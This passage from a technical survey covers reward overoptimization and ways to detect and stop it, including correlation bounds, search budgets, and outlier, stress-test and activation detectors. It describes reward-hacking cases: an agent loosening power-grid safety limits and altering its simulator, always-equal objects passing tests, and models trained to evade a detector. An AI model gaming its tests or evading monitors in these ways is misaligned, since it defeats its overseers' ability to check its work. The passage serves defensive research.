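Later work addresses Wentworth's complaint by measuring agreement on ordinary behaviour and charging for departures from it. *Correlated Proxies* uses the correlation r between proxy and true reward over the states and actions that a base policy visits. It measures movement by the χ² divergence between occupancies, which is the average under the new policy of

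(new occupancy / base occupancy) − 1

The occupancies in this formula are scaled to add up to 1. To estimate the divergence without listing every state, the researchers train a discriminator, a network that learns to distinguish the new policy's behaviour from the base policy's, and calculate the ratio from its output. For a chatbot that gives a single reply, the occupancy is the probability of each reply, which the model can supply.

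Let g be the average proxy gain over the base policy, in standard deviations of the proxy. The paper's theorem guarantees that the new policy has a higher true return than the base policy if

g / √χ² > √(1 − r²)

The left side can't exceed 1, and the right side is the sine of the angle whose cosine is r. So this is the same inequality as before, except that each state and action is weighted by how often the base policy visits it. A correlation of 0.87 requires at least 50% of the steepest rate, as an angle of 30° did.

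A policy that passes this test may still be past its peak. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, derive a sharper lower bound on the true gain, in standard deviations of the true reward:

guaranteed true gain = r × g − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − g²)

With r = 0.8 and illustrative values for the rest, the test requires a ratio above 0.6:

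| χ² | Proxy gain g | g / √χ² | Guaranteed true gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.23 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.28 |
| 4 | 1.30 | 0.65 | 0.13 |
| 9 | 1.50 | 0.50 | −0.36 |

The proxy rises throughout, while the guaranteed gain peaks at the second row and is negative by the last. An owner who trusted the value of r could stop the search where the guaranteed gain is highest, without needing any true scores from that search.

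Both papers use their formulas as training objectives, not as stopping rules. *Correlated Proxies* subtracts a multiple of √χ² from the proxy reward and trains policies in simulations of traffic, a pandemic and insulin dosing, on a small grid, and on a chatbot. In the insulin task, the proxy put the cost of insulin ahead of the patient's health. The base policy had a true return of −72.6 thousand. Training on the proxy gave −599 thousand without the penalty and −47.6 thousand with it, while training on the true reward gave −43.4 thousand. The penalized policies beat the base policy in all five settings, but the paper chose the penalty's strength by looking at true returns, which someone with only a proxy could not do.

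Liu and colleagues instead choose r by its effect on the worst-case return, and acknowledge that there is no principled way to choose it. The choice can greatly affect the result, as it did in a task where a robot waters tomatoes. The proxy also rewards the robot for standing in a sprinkler, where all the plants appear watered. The base policy had a true return of 5.96. Training with r set to 0.4 raised this to 8.24, but training with r at 0.1 or 0.7 lowered it to below 0.2. Liu and colleagues suggest estimating r from a sample of true rewards, or starting with a moderate value if no sample is available.

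The guarantee does not cover behaviour that the base policy never shows, because the correlation is measured only on behaviour that it does show. Liu and colleagues note that the true reward could be arbitrarily bad there. The test is also very strict about rare behaviour. If an output's probability rises from one in a million to one in a hundred, that change alone adds about 100 to χ². With r at 0.9, the average proxy score would then have to rise by more than 4 standard deviations to pass. The same change adds only about 0.08 nats to the KL divergence.

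This strictness would catch an exploit like the stored answers, but it would also stop most useful discoveries, since people run a pipeline search to find things the original pipeline would not do. Detection can also fail. In the pandemic and insulin tasks, the discriminator flagged no behaviour outside the base policy's range, and Liu and colleagues suspect it may have been unable to recognize rare events.

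## Fixing the amount of search in advance

An owner who cannot calculate distances or angles can still decide, before a search starts, how many candidates it may try. Many searches already have such a limit. *HarnessFlow* (2026), which searches over the code around an agent, allows each search 15 attempts, including any that crash. *AgenticEvolve* (2026) evaluates 90 programs per run, under budgets its developers fixed before the formal runs. These limits control costs and make methods comparable, but they aren't based on how well the score tracks true quality, as a budget meant to prevent overoptimization has to be. One relevant fact an owner may know in advance is how much human judgement went into the score.

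### How much search a set of comparisons can support

Aouad and colleagues worked out how far to optimize against a reward model trained on M comparisons. If the policy may move at most K nats from its starting point, the true gain grows roughly as √(min(log M, K)), so further optimization can increase the gain only while K is smaller than log M.

Their model has a large stock of possible answers, each with a true quality drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A prompt makes a random share p of these answers relevant. Someone chooses M pairs of answers without knowing their quality and learns which answer in each pair is better. The policy then picks one relevant answer. Its average gain over a policy that ignores quality satisfies

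gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

The first half of the proof considers only the distance K. Before optimization, the quality of the chosen answer follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Moving probability towards better answers raises the average quality, but it also increases the distance from the original distribution. Raising the average by Δ requires a distance of at least Δ²/(2σ²) nats, which is achieved by shifting the whole distribution up by Δ. A distance of K nats therefore limits Δ to at most σ√(2K). Aouad and colleagues derive the same limit from a general inequality, which bounds the gain by K/t + tσ²/2 for any positive t and is tightest at t = √(2K)/σ.

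The second half considers only the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and the policy has no information about the rest, so picking an unrated answer yields average quality. Even if the comparisons revealed the exact quality of every answer they involved, the policy could do no better than take the best one that suits the prompt, and on average at most 2pM of them do. The expected maximum of N normal draws is at most σ√(2 log N) above the average. Counting the option of taking an unrated answer as one more draw gives a limit of σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)). Both limits always hold, so the smaller one applies.

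The paper recommends letting K grow like log(pM). With M = 300,000 comparisons and p = 0.01, pM is 3,000 and K is about 8, which best-of-n reaches at about 8,100 draws. The gain is then at most about 4.2 standard deviations, however long the search continues. Ten times as much data raises that limit only to about 4.7.

| Comparisons (M) | Relevant share (p) | K = log(pM) | Draws under best-of-n | Limit on gain from data, in standard deviations |
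|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300,000 | 0.0001 | 3.4 | 80 | 2.9 |
| 300,000 | 0.01 | 8.0 | 8,100 | 4.2 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.01 | 10.3 | 81,000 | 4.7 |
| 300,000 | 1 | 12.6 | 810,000 | 5.2 |

The number of draws is about 2.7pM, so an error in p changes that number by the same factor. In practice nobody measures p, which is a simplified stand-in for how well comparisons made for one prompt carry over to others.

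The advice also gives the growth rate of K but not its constant factor. If the right K were half of log(pM), the search in the second row should stop at 147 draws, and if it were double, at 24 million. The theory allows errors this large. To show that large gains are achievable, Aouad and colleagues construct a dataset that compares every pair within a small group of answers. With 300,000 comparisons, the group has 774 members, about 8 of which suit a typical prompt. Choosing the best of those 8 yields a gain of 1.3 to 1.4 standard deviations, far below 4.2. The corresponding K is log(p√(2M)), about 2.0, or 20 draws. The two bounds come within a factor of √2 of each other only for much larger datasets.

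The theory predicts that true quality levels off when search continues past the limit. In the construction, the proxy score is the best possible estimate of each answer's quality given the comparisons. Its average therefore equals the average true quality under any policy that uses only those comparisons, so extra search is wasteful but does not lower true quality. Aouad and colleagues warn that letting K grow faster risks overoptimization, but their theorem does not show this. A real reward model can do worse than the theory predicts, because its errors may be largest on the answers that a long search finds.

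### What the experiment tested

Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard. They trained proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 of its preference labels. They then ran best-of-n on 128 new prompts, with n up to 8,192, and recorded the highest average gold score each proxy reached.

For the smallest proxies, a straight-line fit to √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. The fits to √(log M) explained between 94.7% and 99.2% across all proxy sizes, a second optimization method, and labels with added noise that reversed about a third of them.

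The evidence distinguishes √(log M) from plain log M less clearly. Plain log M explained 99.0% for the smallest proxies and did slightly better when their labels were noisy. √(log M) was significantly better only for the two larger proxies with noiseless labels. Both formulas imply that each extra comparison adds less than the one before.

The experiment is less informative about when to stop. Aouad and colleagues picked the best n for each proxy using the gold scores, which an owner does not have. Their fits describe the peak's height but not its position, so they do not test whether a search that stops at log(pM) nats would end near the peak. The sweep also ended at 8.0 nats, so it would have missed any later peak.

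### Budgets from the size of the error

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, derive a best-of-n budget from a theory in which true quality can fall. It requires two quantities. The first, ε, is the typical (root-mean-square) error of the proxy on the starting policy's answers. The second, C, measures how rare good answers are. If the goal is to match a random answer from the best 1%, C is 100. With quality between 0 and 1 and constant factors left out, the shortfall from that goal is at most about

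C × log(1/ε)/n + √(n × ε²)

The first term shrinks with more draws, because they are more likely to include a good answer. The second grows, because they are also more likely to include a rare answer that the proxy badly overrates. The two terms are equal at

n = (C × log(1/ε)/ε)^(2/3)

With C = 100 and ε = 0.01, the budget is about 1,300 draws, and the shortfall is at most 0.72. With ε = 0.1, the budget falls to about 170 draws, but the bound on the shortfall rises to 2.6, which guarantees nothing on a scale from 0 to 1. The formula is therefore informative only for very accurate proxies.

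An owner could estimate ε by getting true scores for a random sample of answers, but the sample might miss the errors that matter. If one answer in 10,000 is an exploit that the proxy overrates by the full range of the scale, ε is at least 0.01, even if the proxy scores every other answer perfectly. A random sample of a few hundred answers would probably contain no such exploit. C is harder to estimate because it depends on good answers that nobody has identified yet.

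Huang and colleagues acknowledge that it may be impossible to know when overoptimization starts, especially for a single prompt. They propose a different sampling method that limits how much more likely any answer can become, so drawing more answers cannot lower quality below a guaranteed minimum. But the best limit depends on the same two unknowns.

Another way to set a budget is to decide how much harm is acceptable. *New paper* (2015), a post by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, presents Jessica Taylor's quantilizer, a design that ranks the actions in a trusted distribution by score and picks one at random from the top share q. No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as before, so the expected harm is at most 1/q times that of the trusted distribution, or 100 times for the top 1%.

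Similar reasoning works for best-of-n, which cannot make any candidate more than n times as likely. If 1 in 10,000 ordinary candidates is harmful and the owner accepts a 1% risk, 100 draws keep the risk within that limit, whatever is wrong with the proxy. The owner still has to know how often ordinary candidates cause harm. In a pipeline search, where proposals build on earlier winners, the factors multiply from round to round. Ten rounds of picking the better of two candidates can make a particular series of edits up to 1,024 times as likely.

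### A capable optimizer with a thin objective

In the theory of Aouad and colleagues, the worst result of too much optimization is wasted effort. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy give conditions under which too much optimization is catastrophic. They call a result catastrophic if it falls below a chosen safety threshold, which lies between the results of two baseline agents. The first agent knows nothing about the world or its designer's wishes, so it is useless but mostly harmless. The second is highly capable and pursues an arbitrary goal, and it may do far worse.

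Their example is a coding agent that maintains the software for a power grid. Its reward depends on having few outages and passing regular simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them and then alters the simulator to keep passing the tests. A less competent agent would struggle to get any change accepted.

The main theorem is that a proxy must contain at least D/a bits of information about the true goal to keep such an agent above the safety threshold. Each outcome has some chance, averaged over possible environments, that a capable agent could bring it about, and a is the highest of these chances. D depends on how far the threshold is above what arbitrary goals achieve. The designer cannot know which outcomes will be possible, so the proxy has to identify enough safe outcomes that at least one will be possible.

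For example, if the threshold is 0.5 and arbitrary goals achieve about 0.001, D is 4 bits. If a is one in a billion, the proxy needs at least 4 billion bits. A comparison supplies at most one bit, so 300,000 comparisons would supply less than a ten-thousandth of that.

The theorem assumes that the value of each outcome is independent of all the others, so learning that one blackout is bad gives no information about the next. Marklund and colleagues also consider groups of outcomes that share the same value. They argue that the requirement stays enormous, but their argument assumes that the outcomes in a group are either all possible or all impossible. A capable agent could nearly always reach some outcome in a broad group such as "the power stays on", so a would be close to 1 and the requirement would drop to a few bits. The theorem describes one way catastrophe could happen, but it is weak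 evidence about how much information a real objective needs.

Marklund and colleagues list early stopping as a possible remedy because it limits what the agent learns about its environment. They support this with the paper's other theorem, Goldilocks' law, which guarantees gains from a sufficiently limited agent. But the theorem guarantees only that some proxy would work, and an owner may have a different one.

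### What to count in a pipeline search

If a judge model scores the pipelines, M would be the number of human comparisons used to train the judge. If the judge is a general-purpose language model, the owner usually doesn't know that number or what share of the comparisons is relevant to the task.

K is no easier to define. If every candidate pipeline counts as one independent draw, the 15 attempts in *HarnessFlow* amount to 1.8 nats and the 90 programs in *AgenticEvolve* to 3.5. The log(pM) rule would allow all 90 programs given about 33 relevant comparisons, so it would permit almost any search an owner could afford. The rule therefore offers little protection where exploits are as common as they were among submitted GPU kernels. Counting pipelines also understates the pressure on their outputs, because one edit can change every answer a pipeline gives.

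When a set of tasks scores the pipelines, the number of tasks offers a firmer basis for a budget. Russo and Zou (2015), in *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, prove that the winner's score overstates its true average by at most

σ × √(2I/T)

on average, where T is the number of tasks and σ describes the spread of scores on a single task. For scores between 0 and 1, σ = 0.5 is always enough. I is the information, in nats, that the choice of winner carries about the noise in the scores. Choosing from a fixed list of c candidates uses at most log c nats.

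An owner who accepts an overstatement of 5 points therefore has a budget of 1.28 nats with 256 tasks, enough for 3 candidates. With 1,000 tasks, the budget is 5 nats, enough for 148 candidates. The budget grows much faster than under the log(pM) rule because every task tests every candidate, while a comparison covers only two answers.

In an actual search, each proposal depends on earlier scores, and the information used adds up. Russo and Zou suggest limiting the total in advance and stopping when the search reaches the limit. Adding random noise to the reported scores makes them less informative, so the search can run longer before it has to stop. In their model, the error after k queries grows as the fourth root of k with noise, but can grow as the square root without it.

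This accounting becomes very difficult if the proposer can read full transcripts from the scoring tasks. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) describes a method that reveals only whether each change passed. Twenty of these yes-or-no decisions use at most 13.9 nats, but keeping the overstatement under 5 points by Russo and Zou's bound would still take about 2,800 tasks. The paper notes that reusing a benchmark often causes less overfitting than worst-case theory predicts, so such budgets may be stricter than necessary.

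Some of Hu and Tang's results allow a rough check of the bound. In longer GEPA runs on TREC with 16 validation tasks, the pool grew to 91 prompts and the score overstated the gain by 26.5 points. For a fixed list of that size, the bound would be 38 points. With 256 tasks and 9 prompts, the bound would be 6.6 points, and the score did not overstate the gain. The score was especially misleading when a search on 16 tasks was continued. When Hu and Tang restarted GEPA from its own best prompt, the score rose by another 25 points on each of two benchmarks, but the real gains were 1.6 and 4.1.

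Aggarwal and colleagues used even less evidence when they had a coding agent search for ways to predict a model's full benchmark score from 32 tasks, using results from six other models. Over 34 candidate methods, the error on those six models fell from 2.43 points to 0.01. The error on a seventh model, which the agent never saw, rose from 3.90 to 4.00. Stopping sooner would have saved effort but barely changed the error on the seventh model.

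When tuning prompts, an owner can limit the text instead of the number of candidates. Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025), in *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, use an error bound that penalizes a prompt more the less likely a language model would be to write it. They tuned prompts for detecting hate speech on at most 160 labelled examples. The prompt "Is this hate speech?" had a penalty of 17 nats, and the bound put its error below 47%, while its test error was 11%. A longer prompt tuned only for accuracy had a penalty of 83 nats and a test error of 14%, but its bound was 163%, too high to rule out any error rate.

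*On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (Yu, Liu et al., 2026) proves that the number of tasks needed for a prompt's results to carry over to new tasks grows roughly in proportion to the prompt's length. Capping prompt length before the search would therefore limit overfitting however many rounds follow. But a cap may be too cautious, since GEPA's prompts can grow to a page and still improve results on held-out tasks.

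Search budgets based on the number of tasks limit only luck and overfitting, so they would allow a very long search on a large task set even if the score is flawed.

If the budget is small, a better judge can help far more than a longer search. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) compares two judges in an idealized model with normally distributed scores. One picks the better of two candidates 61.5% of the time and the other 79.4%. The weaker judge needs 907 candidates to match what the stronger one gains from 8. The model contains no exploits, but in a real search each of the 899 extra candidates would be another chance to find one.

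## Warning signs that need few or no new true labels

Unlike a budget fixed in advance, a detector responds to what the search finds. It computes a number during optimization, and the owner stops the search when that number crosses a threshold. Proxy scores alone cannot show when true quality starts to fall, so the number must draw on other information, such as the reward model's internals, deliberately altered answers, a second scorer, or the activations of the model being trained. Each choice is a guess about what exploits look like, and the detector misses exploits that look different.

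### Outliers inside a reward model

An ordinary reward model reads an answer and returns a score. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, built one that first compresses the answer into a short vector, for example 128 numbers, and then calculates the score from those numbers alone. Training minimizes

(error in predicting which answer people preferred) + β × (KL divergence of the vector's distribution from a standard normal distribution)

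The second term penalizes the information the vector carries, so training tends to remove details that do not help predict preferences, such as length.

The detector checks whether a policy's answers still resemble those of the starting model in this compressed space:

1. Collect answers from the starting model and calculate the mean μ and covariance Σ of their vectors.
2. For each answer the policy writes during training, take its vector s and calculate the squared Mahalanobis distance, D² = (s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ).
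3. Compare D² with a chi-squared distribution, which it would roughly follow if the starting model had written the answer. Flag the answer if the p-value is below 0.01.
4. Track the share of answers flagged, and stop when it rises sharply.

Mahalanobis distance measures each deviation against the normal variation in that direction. Suppose the vector has only two numbers, and the starting model's answers have a standard deviation of 3 in the first and 0.5 in the second. An answer 2 units off in the first has a p-value of 0.80 and passes, while an answer 2 units off in the second has a p-value of 0.0003, although the ordinary distance is the same. Miao and colleagues tried ordinary distance and the angle between vectors, but neither separated exploits from normal answers.

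The detector was tested on four language models and 15 datasets. GPT-4 labelled an answer as an exploit if it was badly repetitive, needlessly cautious or off topic. These answers were far from the starting model's, while the policy's other answers stayed close. The share of flagged answers was low early in training and later rose abruptly.

The early-stopping experiment trained Llama2-7B against an ordinary reward model and used the flagged share to decide when to stop. GPT-4 then compared the policy's answers with the untrained model's on AlpacaFarm and Anthropic-Helpful prompts. The policy stopped early had a substantially higher win rate than one trained to the end, and also beat one trained with a KL penalty.

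That comparison probably makes the detector look better than it is. Both sets consist mainly of ordinary requests for help, where the KL penalty did worst in the paper's other experiments. When Miao and colleagues trained Llama2-7B with their own reward model, it beat the KL-penalized policy in 64% of comparisons on Anthropic-Helpful and lost 10%. On Anthropic-Harmless, a set of prompts about harmful topics, it won 35% and lost 28%. Exploits were also more common on the harmful topics, so a stopping test there would have been more informative. Since GPT-4 both labelled the exploits and judged the final answers, an exploit that fooled GPT-4 would not have counted against the method.

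Miao and colleagues do not specify what flagged share should stop the run. *InfoRM* (2024), an earlier version of the work with a different outlier index, gives an explicit rule that halts training when the latest change in the index is more than 10 times the average of all earlier changes. This catches a sudden jump but misses a steady climb, where each change equals the average of the earlier ones. Even if each change were twice as large as the last, the rule would not stop training until the eleventh check, when the changes had grown about a thousandfold. The rule also stops training when the index falls suddenly.

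Longer vectors can also make exploits harder to detect. Suppose an exploit shifts answers by 4 standard deviations in a single direction and changes nothing else. The test flags about 87% of such answers when the vector has two numbers, but about 9% when it has 128, because normal variation in the other 127 hides the shift. Miao and colleagues also transform the vectors to bring out local differences, which may restore some of the lost sensitivity.

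The method depends on the compressed reward model because outliers in an ordinary one did not reliably correspond to exploits. An owner with an existing reward model would therefore have to train a second one as the detector. Compression can also make the detector miss exploits. If the training comparisons never rewarded accuracy, for instance, the vector may contain no information about accuracy, and a fluent false answer will fall in the middle of the cluster.

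### Stress tests of the scorer

Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2026), in *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*, start from the idea that an exploit's high score depends on features that should not matter. If so, changing those features should make the score drop. For each answer, their test creates five versions with a different format and the same content, for example by turning paragraphs into bullet points or removing headers. It creates five more with the same format and reworded or condensed content. The judge scores them all, and the test calculates

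format effect = original score − average score of the reformatted versions

content effect = original score − average score of the reworded versions

G = format effect / (format effect + content effect)

A tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero. If G is above 0.6, the test flags the answer as an exploit. In one of the paper's examples, a clear, concise summary has a format effect of 0.08 and a content effect of 0.15, so G is 0.35 and the summary passes.

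The ratio G is unreliable when rewording raises the score. Another example is a repetitive answer full of headers, with effects of 0.31 (format) and −0.12. Its G is 1.6, although the paper describes G as lying between 0 and 1. The test still flags this answer, but with a format effect of 0.10, G would have been −5 and the answer would have passed, even though formatting accounted for all of its advantage.

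Despite its name, the content effect mostly measures how sensitive the judge is to wording rather than substance. This is because an automatic check discards any version, including the reworded ones, whose meaning differs too much from the original.

Akter and colleagues combine this test with two other detectors. One raises an alarm if the correlation between the judge's scores and human ratings drops unusually far. The other looks for answers that reach the right result through invalid reasoning.

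They ran the combination in 32 conditions (four tasks × two model sizes × two training methods × two judges). In each condition, they sampled answers from 10 checkpoints (saved versions of the model). Three human raters labelled 1,200 pairs of answers in total, and about 17% contained exploits.

The paper's headline precision (the share of flagged answers that really were exploits) is 74.2%, and its headline recall (the share of exploits flagged) is 78.6%. These figures are the same as those for one condition, in which an 8-billion-parameter model learned to summarize posts with GPT-4 as judge. In the paper's comparison with other methods, the full detector has 71.7% precision and 75.2% recall. At those rates, it catches about 154 of the 205 exploits among 1,200 answers and wrongly flags about 61 honest answers.

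Precision depends on how common exploits are. If they make up 1% of answers, as they might early in a search, then with the same recall and the same false alarm rate, only about one flagged answer in nine would be an exploit. *EvalStop* (2026) describes an extreme case, a rule that stops every training run. Its precision equals the share of runs that go wrong, so its precision can look good even though the rule detects nothing.

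A stopping rule also has to turn flags on individual answers into a single decision about whether to stop. Akter and colleagues intervene when more than 10% of a batch is flagged. If 6.2% of honest answers are flagged, as in their main setting, a batch of 50 honest answers will exceed that limit about 9% of the time. Over ten independent checks, the chance of at least one false stop is about 60%. Larger batches would greatly reduce that chance.

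#### How early the warning comes

The detector first raised an alarm a median of three checkpoints (interquartile range two to four) before people noticed a decline in quality, which is a long lead in a run of ten checkpoints. But Akter and colleagues count a decline as noticeable only when people prefer the model's answers less than half the time. Quality could have peaked well before then, so the alarm may still come after the peak.

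The alarm times also conflict with the paper's protocol, which uses the first five checkpoints for calibration and allows no alarms during them. On summarization, the correlation tracker raised its alarm at checkpoint 4 with one judge and checkpoint 3 with the other. An owner who followed the protocol would have had no alarm before checkpoint 6.

#### Where human labels come in

Akter and colleagues' claim that the method needs no new human labels after calibration is only partly true. The threshold of 0.6 comes from human-labelled exploits. Calibration takes 100 human-rated samples, and the protocol calls for recalibration every 20 checkpoints or when the answers shift noticeably. The correlation tracker depends even more on human labels, because measuring how well the judge agrees with people at checkpoint 8 requires some human ratings from around that checkpoint. In the experiments, the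 researchers collected human preferences at every checkpoint.

An owner could drop the tracker. On the 1,200 labelled pairs, this lowered the F1 score (an average of precision and recall, where 1 is perfect) only from 0.734 to 0.706. The threshold also seems to carry over fairly well to model families the detector was not calibrated on. Without retuning, the combined detector scored 0.741 on Mistral and 0.727 on Qwen.

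The tracker matters more for exploits that do not depend on format. Akter and colleagues collected 150 examples each of three such exploits and measured how many each detector caught:

| Kind of exploit | Stress test alone | Correlation tracker alone | All detectors combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depends on format | 76% | 48% | 79% |
| Confident false statements | 14% | 70% | 72% |
| Agreeing with whatever the user believes | 12% | 67% | 71% |
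| Invented citations | 18% | 71% | 75% |

The judge rewards false statements whether they appear in paragraphs or bullet points. The part of the detector that works without new human ratings therefore catches few of the most harmful exploits.

Akter and colleagues also tried a threshold that needs no labels, set at the 90th percentile of recent values of G. Its F1 score was 0.726, almost as high as the fixed threshold's. But it only flags answers that are extreme compared with others in the same run, so an exploit present from the beginning would raise the threshold.

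### Disagreement among scorers

Reward models trained on different samples of data should each have their own quirks. They will tend to give similar scores to ordinary answers and different scores to an answer that exploits one model's quirks. An owner can therefore score each new candidate with all of them and stop the search when the spread of scores grows. A simpler version, like the split-data experiment that Lambert describes, keeps one scorer out of the search and stops when the scores from that scorer level off while the search's own score keeps rising.

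Akter and colleagues report an F1 score of 0.687 for disagreement among reward models and 0.734 for their own detector. The comparison is rough, because another table in the paper lists the same 0.687 for a method called judge ensembling and 0.66 for disagreement between judges. The test set also has only about 205 exploits, which gives recall alone a standard error of about 3 points, so the gap between the methods could be much smaller or larger than it looks. Even so, disagreement scores close to a more complicated detector and needs no human ratings during the search.

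The spread between scorers misses any error they share. Suppose each scorer's error has a variance of 1, and 80% of that variance is common to all of them. The spread reflects only the other 20%. An owner who averages five scorers and treats their errors as independent would estimate from that spread that the average's error has a variance of 0.2/5 = 0.04. The true variance is 0.8 + 0.04 = 0.84, which is 21 times as large.

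Searching against the average score makes the problem worse. Averaging cancels most of the scorers' individual errors, so candidates reach the top mainly through true quality or shared error. In this example, 95% of the winner's expected error is shared, and shared error causes no differences between the scorers' outputs.

Scorers trained on the same comparisons share any bias in those comparisons, but even separately built scorers can share a flaw. For instance, the self-praising refusals that Liu and colleagues found fooled both gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1, so an alarm based on disagreement between those two might well have missed them. Miao and colleagues also trained policies against groups of reward models, including one version that lowers the reward when the models disagree. Judged by outliers in the paper's compressed space, these policies produced fewer exploits than one trained on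 a single ordinary reward model, but they still produced some.

Disagreement between scorers can also raise false alarms. They are likely to differ on any answer unlike those they learned from, including a good one. A search that has found a better method may therefore look the same as one that has found a quirk in a scorer.

### Distance from the starting system

The warning sign that needs the fewest resources is KL divergence from the starting system. An owner can stop the search when it reaches a set limit, without any labels or an extra scorer. In Akter and colleagues' comparison, a baseline based on KL divergence had an F1 score of 0.652, which was higher than the 0.534 of a detector that uses only length but lower than the scores of the other methods discussed here.

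Distance carries some information because a policy that has barely moved has had little chance to exploit anything, but it doesn't show whether the movement was good. In the earlier example of two worlds with identical scores, the distance is the same whether the high scorers are exploits or breakthroughs. The owner has to set a limit on distance without knowing which they are. Training loss is no better. *EvalStop* notes that it never rises in either healthy or exploiting runs, so it cannot fully separate the two.

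The outlier detector also measures distance, so it works only if exploits are further away than improvements. This was true in Miao and colleagues' tests, where the policies were learning to give somewhat better answers to familiar kinds of chat prompts. A search that changes how a system works has more ways to produce systems that are both different and better.

### Signals inside the model

Exploitation may leave traces inside a model before it shows up in the results. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (Beigi, Jin and Huang, 2026) looked for these traces in reinforcement learning on programming problems. The proxy reward was the share of tests passed in an incomplete test suite with three known holes. One hole let a program pass every equality check by returning an object that always compares as equal. The true score came from a complete test suite and was never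 used in training.

To measure what the model had learned, they assembled a fixed set of programs that passed the incomplete tests and failed the complete ones. At each checkpoint, they showed the model a problem and one of these programs and asked whether the program solved the problem, whether the tests would accept it, and how it might get past them. Two other language models graded the replies from 0 to 5. The warning score was the share of programs for which all three replies scored at least 4.

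In their main run, with a 14-billion-parameter coding model, the signs appeared in this order:

| Event | Training step |
|---|---|
| Model can assess whether a program is correct | 27 |
| Model can predict what the tests accept | 47 |
| True pass rate peaks, at 49% | about 100 |
| Model can explain how to exploit the tests | 103 |
| Warning score reaches 0.35 | 124 |
| At least 25% of programs are exploits, at two checks in a row | 164 |

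The warning score signals sustained exploitation about 40 steps before it begins. It also predicts future exploits better than the current exploit rate does. Among checkpoints where fewer than 5% of programs were exploits, those with a high warning score averaged a 37% exploit rate 20 steps later. Checkpoints with a low warning score averaged 25%, even though 15% to 30% of their programs were already exploits.

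For deciding when to stop, though, it matters more that the true pass rate peaked about 24 steps before the warning. It ended at 12%, so stopping at step 124 would probably have avoided most of the damage but missed the best version. A rule based only on the third question would have fired almost exactly at the peak, and one based on the first question would have fired more than 70 steps before it. Beigi and colleagues chose these thresholds to describe runs they had already seen, so they may not mark the peak in another run.

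Beigi and colleagues also searched for the same three abilities in the model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers. For each ability, they averaged the activations on programs where the model's replies scored high, subtracted the average where they scored low, and tracked the difference as a direction. The activations moved along these directions four to seven steps before the corresponding abilities appeared in the replies. Removing all three directions cut the rate of exploits by 26 percentage points and hardly changed ordinary coding accuracy, so the directions seem to contribute to exploits. But they were calculated from the model at step 200, after exploitation had taken over, so an owner could use them only in a later run.

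The fixed set of programs is another limitation, because building it takes a complete test suite and examples of exploits. An owner would therefore need to know the scorer's flaws beforehand, and would usually do better to fix them.

The warning score also measures what a model is able to do, whether or not it does it. At step 180, Beigi and colleagues switched one copy of the model to the true reward. Exploits fell from 40% of its programs to 3%, while the warning score stayed at about 0.73. When they brought back the flawed tests, sustained exploitation returned in 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time. The high score correctly signaled the risk of continuing with a flawed scorer, though it was a poor measure of the current version's quality. A more capable model might be able to exploit the tests, and so have a high score, before any training.

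Reading the model's written reasoning would be simpler, but it reveals less. When Beigi and colleagues asked the model directly about its exploits, about a third of what it could explain had been missing from its written reasoning during training.

*Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) looks for warning signs within a single answer. It breaks a model's activations into simpler features and uses a small classifier to estimate, word by word, whether the model is reward hacking. The signal often appeared before the final output, but its pattern over time differed between models, and the tests covered one benchmark and a few model families.

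### When a pipeline changes and the weights do not

These experiments were mainly on models whose weights were changing. Pipeline search usually leaves the weights fixed, and this difference affects some detectors much more than others.

Disagreement between scorers carries over most easily, because any scorer can rate any pipeline's output. Lumer and colleagues did a small version of this check by having a model from another company rescore 12 of their tasks. The owner should choose scorers as different as possible, preferably not all language models. A program that checks whether cited pages exist misses different errors than a judge that reads the report.

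Stress tests also need only the outputs and the scorer. With five versions of each kind, they take ten extra scorings per answer, which is practical if the owner tests only candidates that take the lead. The right alteration depends on the task. Renaming a variable in each test program would probably have exposed the *SpecBench* compiler that looked up stored answers, because the altered programs would no longer have matched its table, while a real compiler would still have worked. Changing the input between calls should expose a GPU kernel that returns a stored copy of its first answer. The owner has to guess which irrelevant features an exploit might rely on, but doesn't need true scores for the candidates.

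The outlier detector works on outputs too, so in principle it could compare a new pipeline's answers with the original's. It needs a compressed reward model suited to the task, which few owners will have if their scorer is a general-purpose language model. It also needs many answers from the original pipeline. With 128 numbers per answer, Mahalanobis distance can't be calculated from 128 answers or fewer, and reliable estimates take many more. These answers don't need labels, so collecting them takes mainly computing time. False alarms are a bigger problem, because a legitimate improvement, such as a new retrieval tool or report layout, can change every answer at once.

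KL divergence remains hard to apply to a whole pipeline, and internal signals become much less useful. A model with fixed weights doesn't gradually learn to exploit the scorer, so there is no trend to track across checkpoints. An owner with access to the activations could still monitor individual answers, but would need a new classifier whenever the search swapped in a different model. An exploit in ordinary code, such as the compiler's table, doesn't show up in any model's activations when it runs.

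The closest equivalent for a pipeline would be to question the model that proposes the edits. For each new leader, the owner could ask whether the change really improves performance on the task, why the scorer prefers it, and whether it would still help under a different scorer. Zhao and colleagues tried a similar self-critique, which helped on kernels at some settings and hurt on other problems. Their agent reviewed its own search, so a separate model might do better.

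If a detector rejects candidates while the search continues, the search also selects for passing the detector, and candidates that evade it will accumulate. Akter and colleagues tested a stronger form of this by training models with a description of the stress test and instructions to evade it. Precision fell from 74.2% to 65.9%, and the false alarm rate rose to 12.3%. In a pipeline search, a proposer that can read the scoring code and logs may also find the detector there. Keeping the detector out of those files helps, as does halting the search at the first confirmed alarm, before later candidates can adapt to it.

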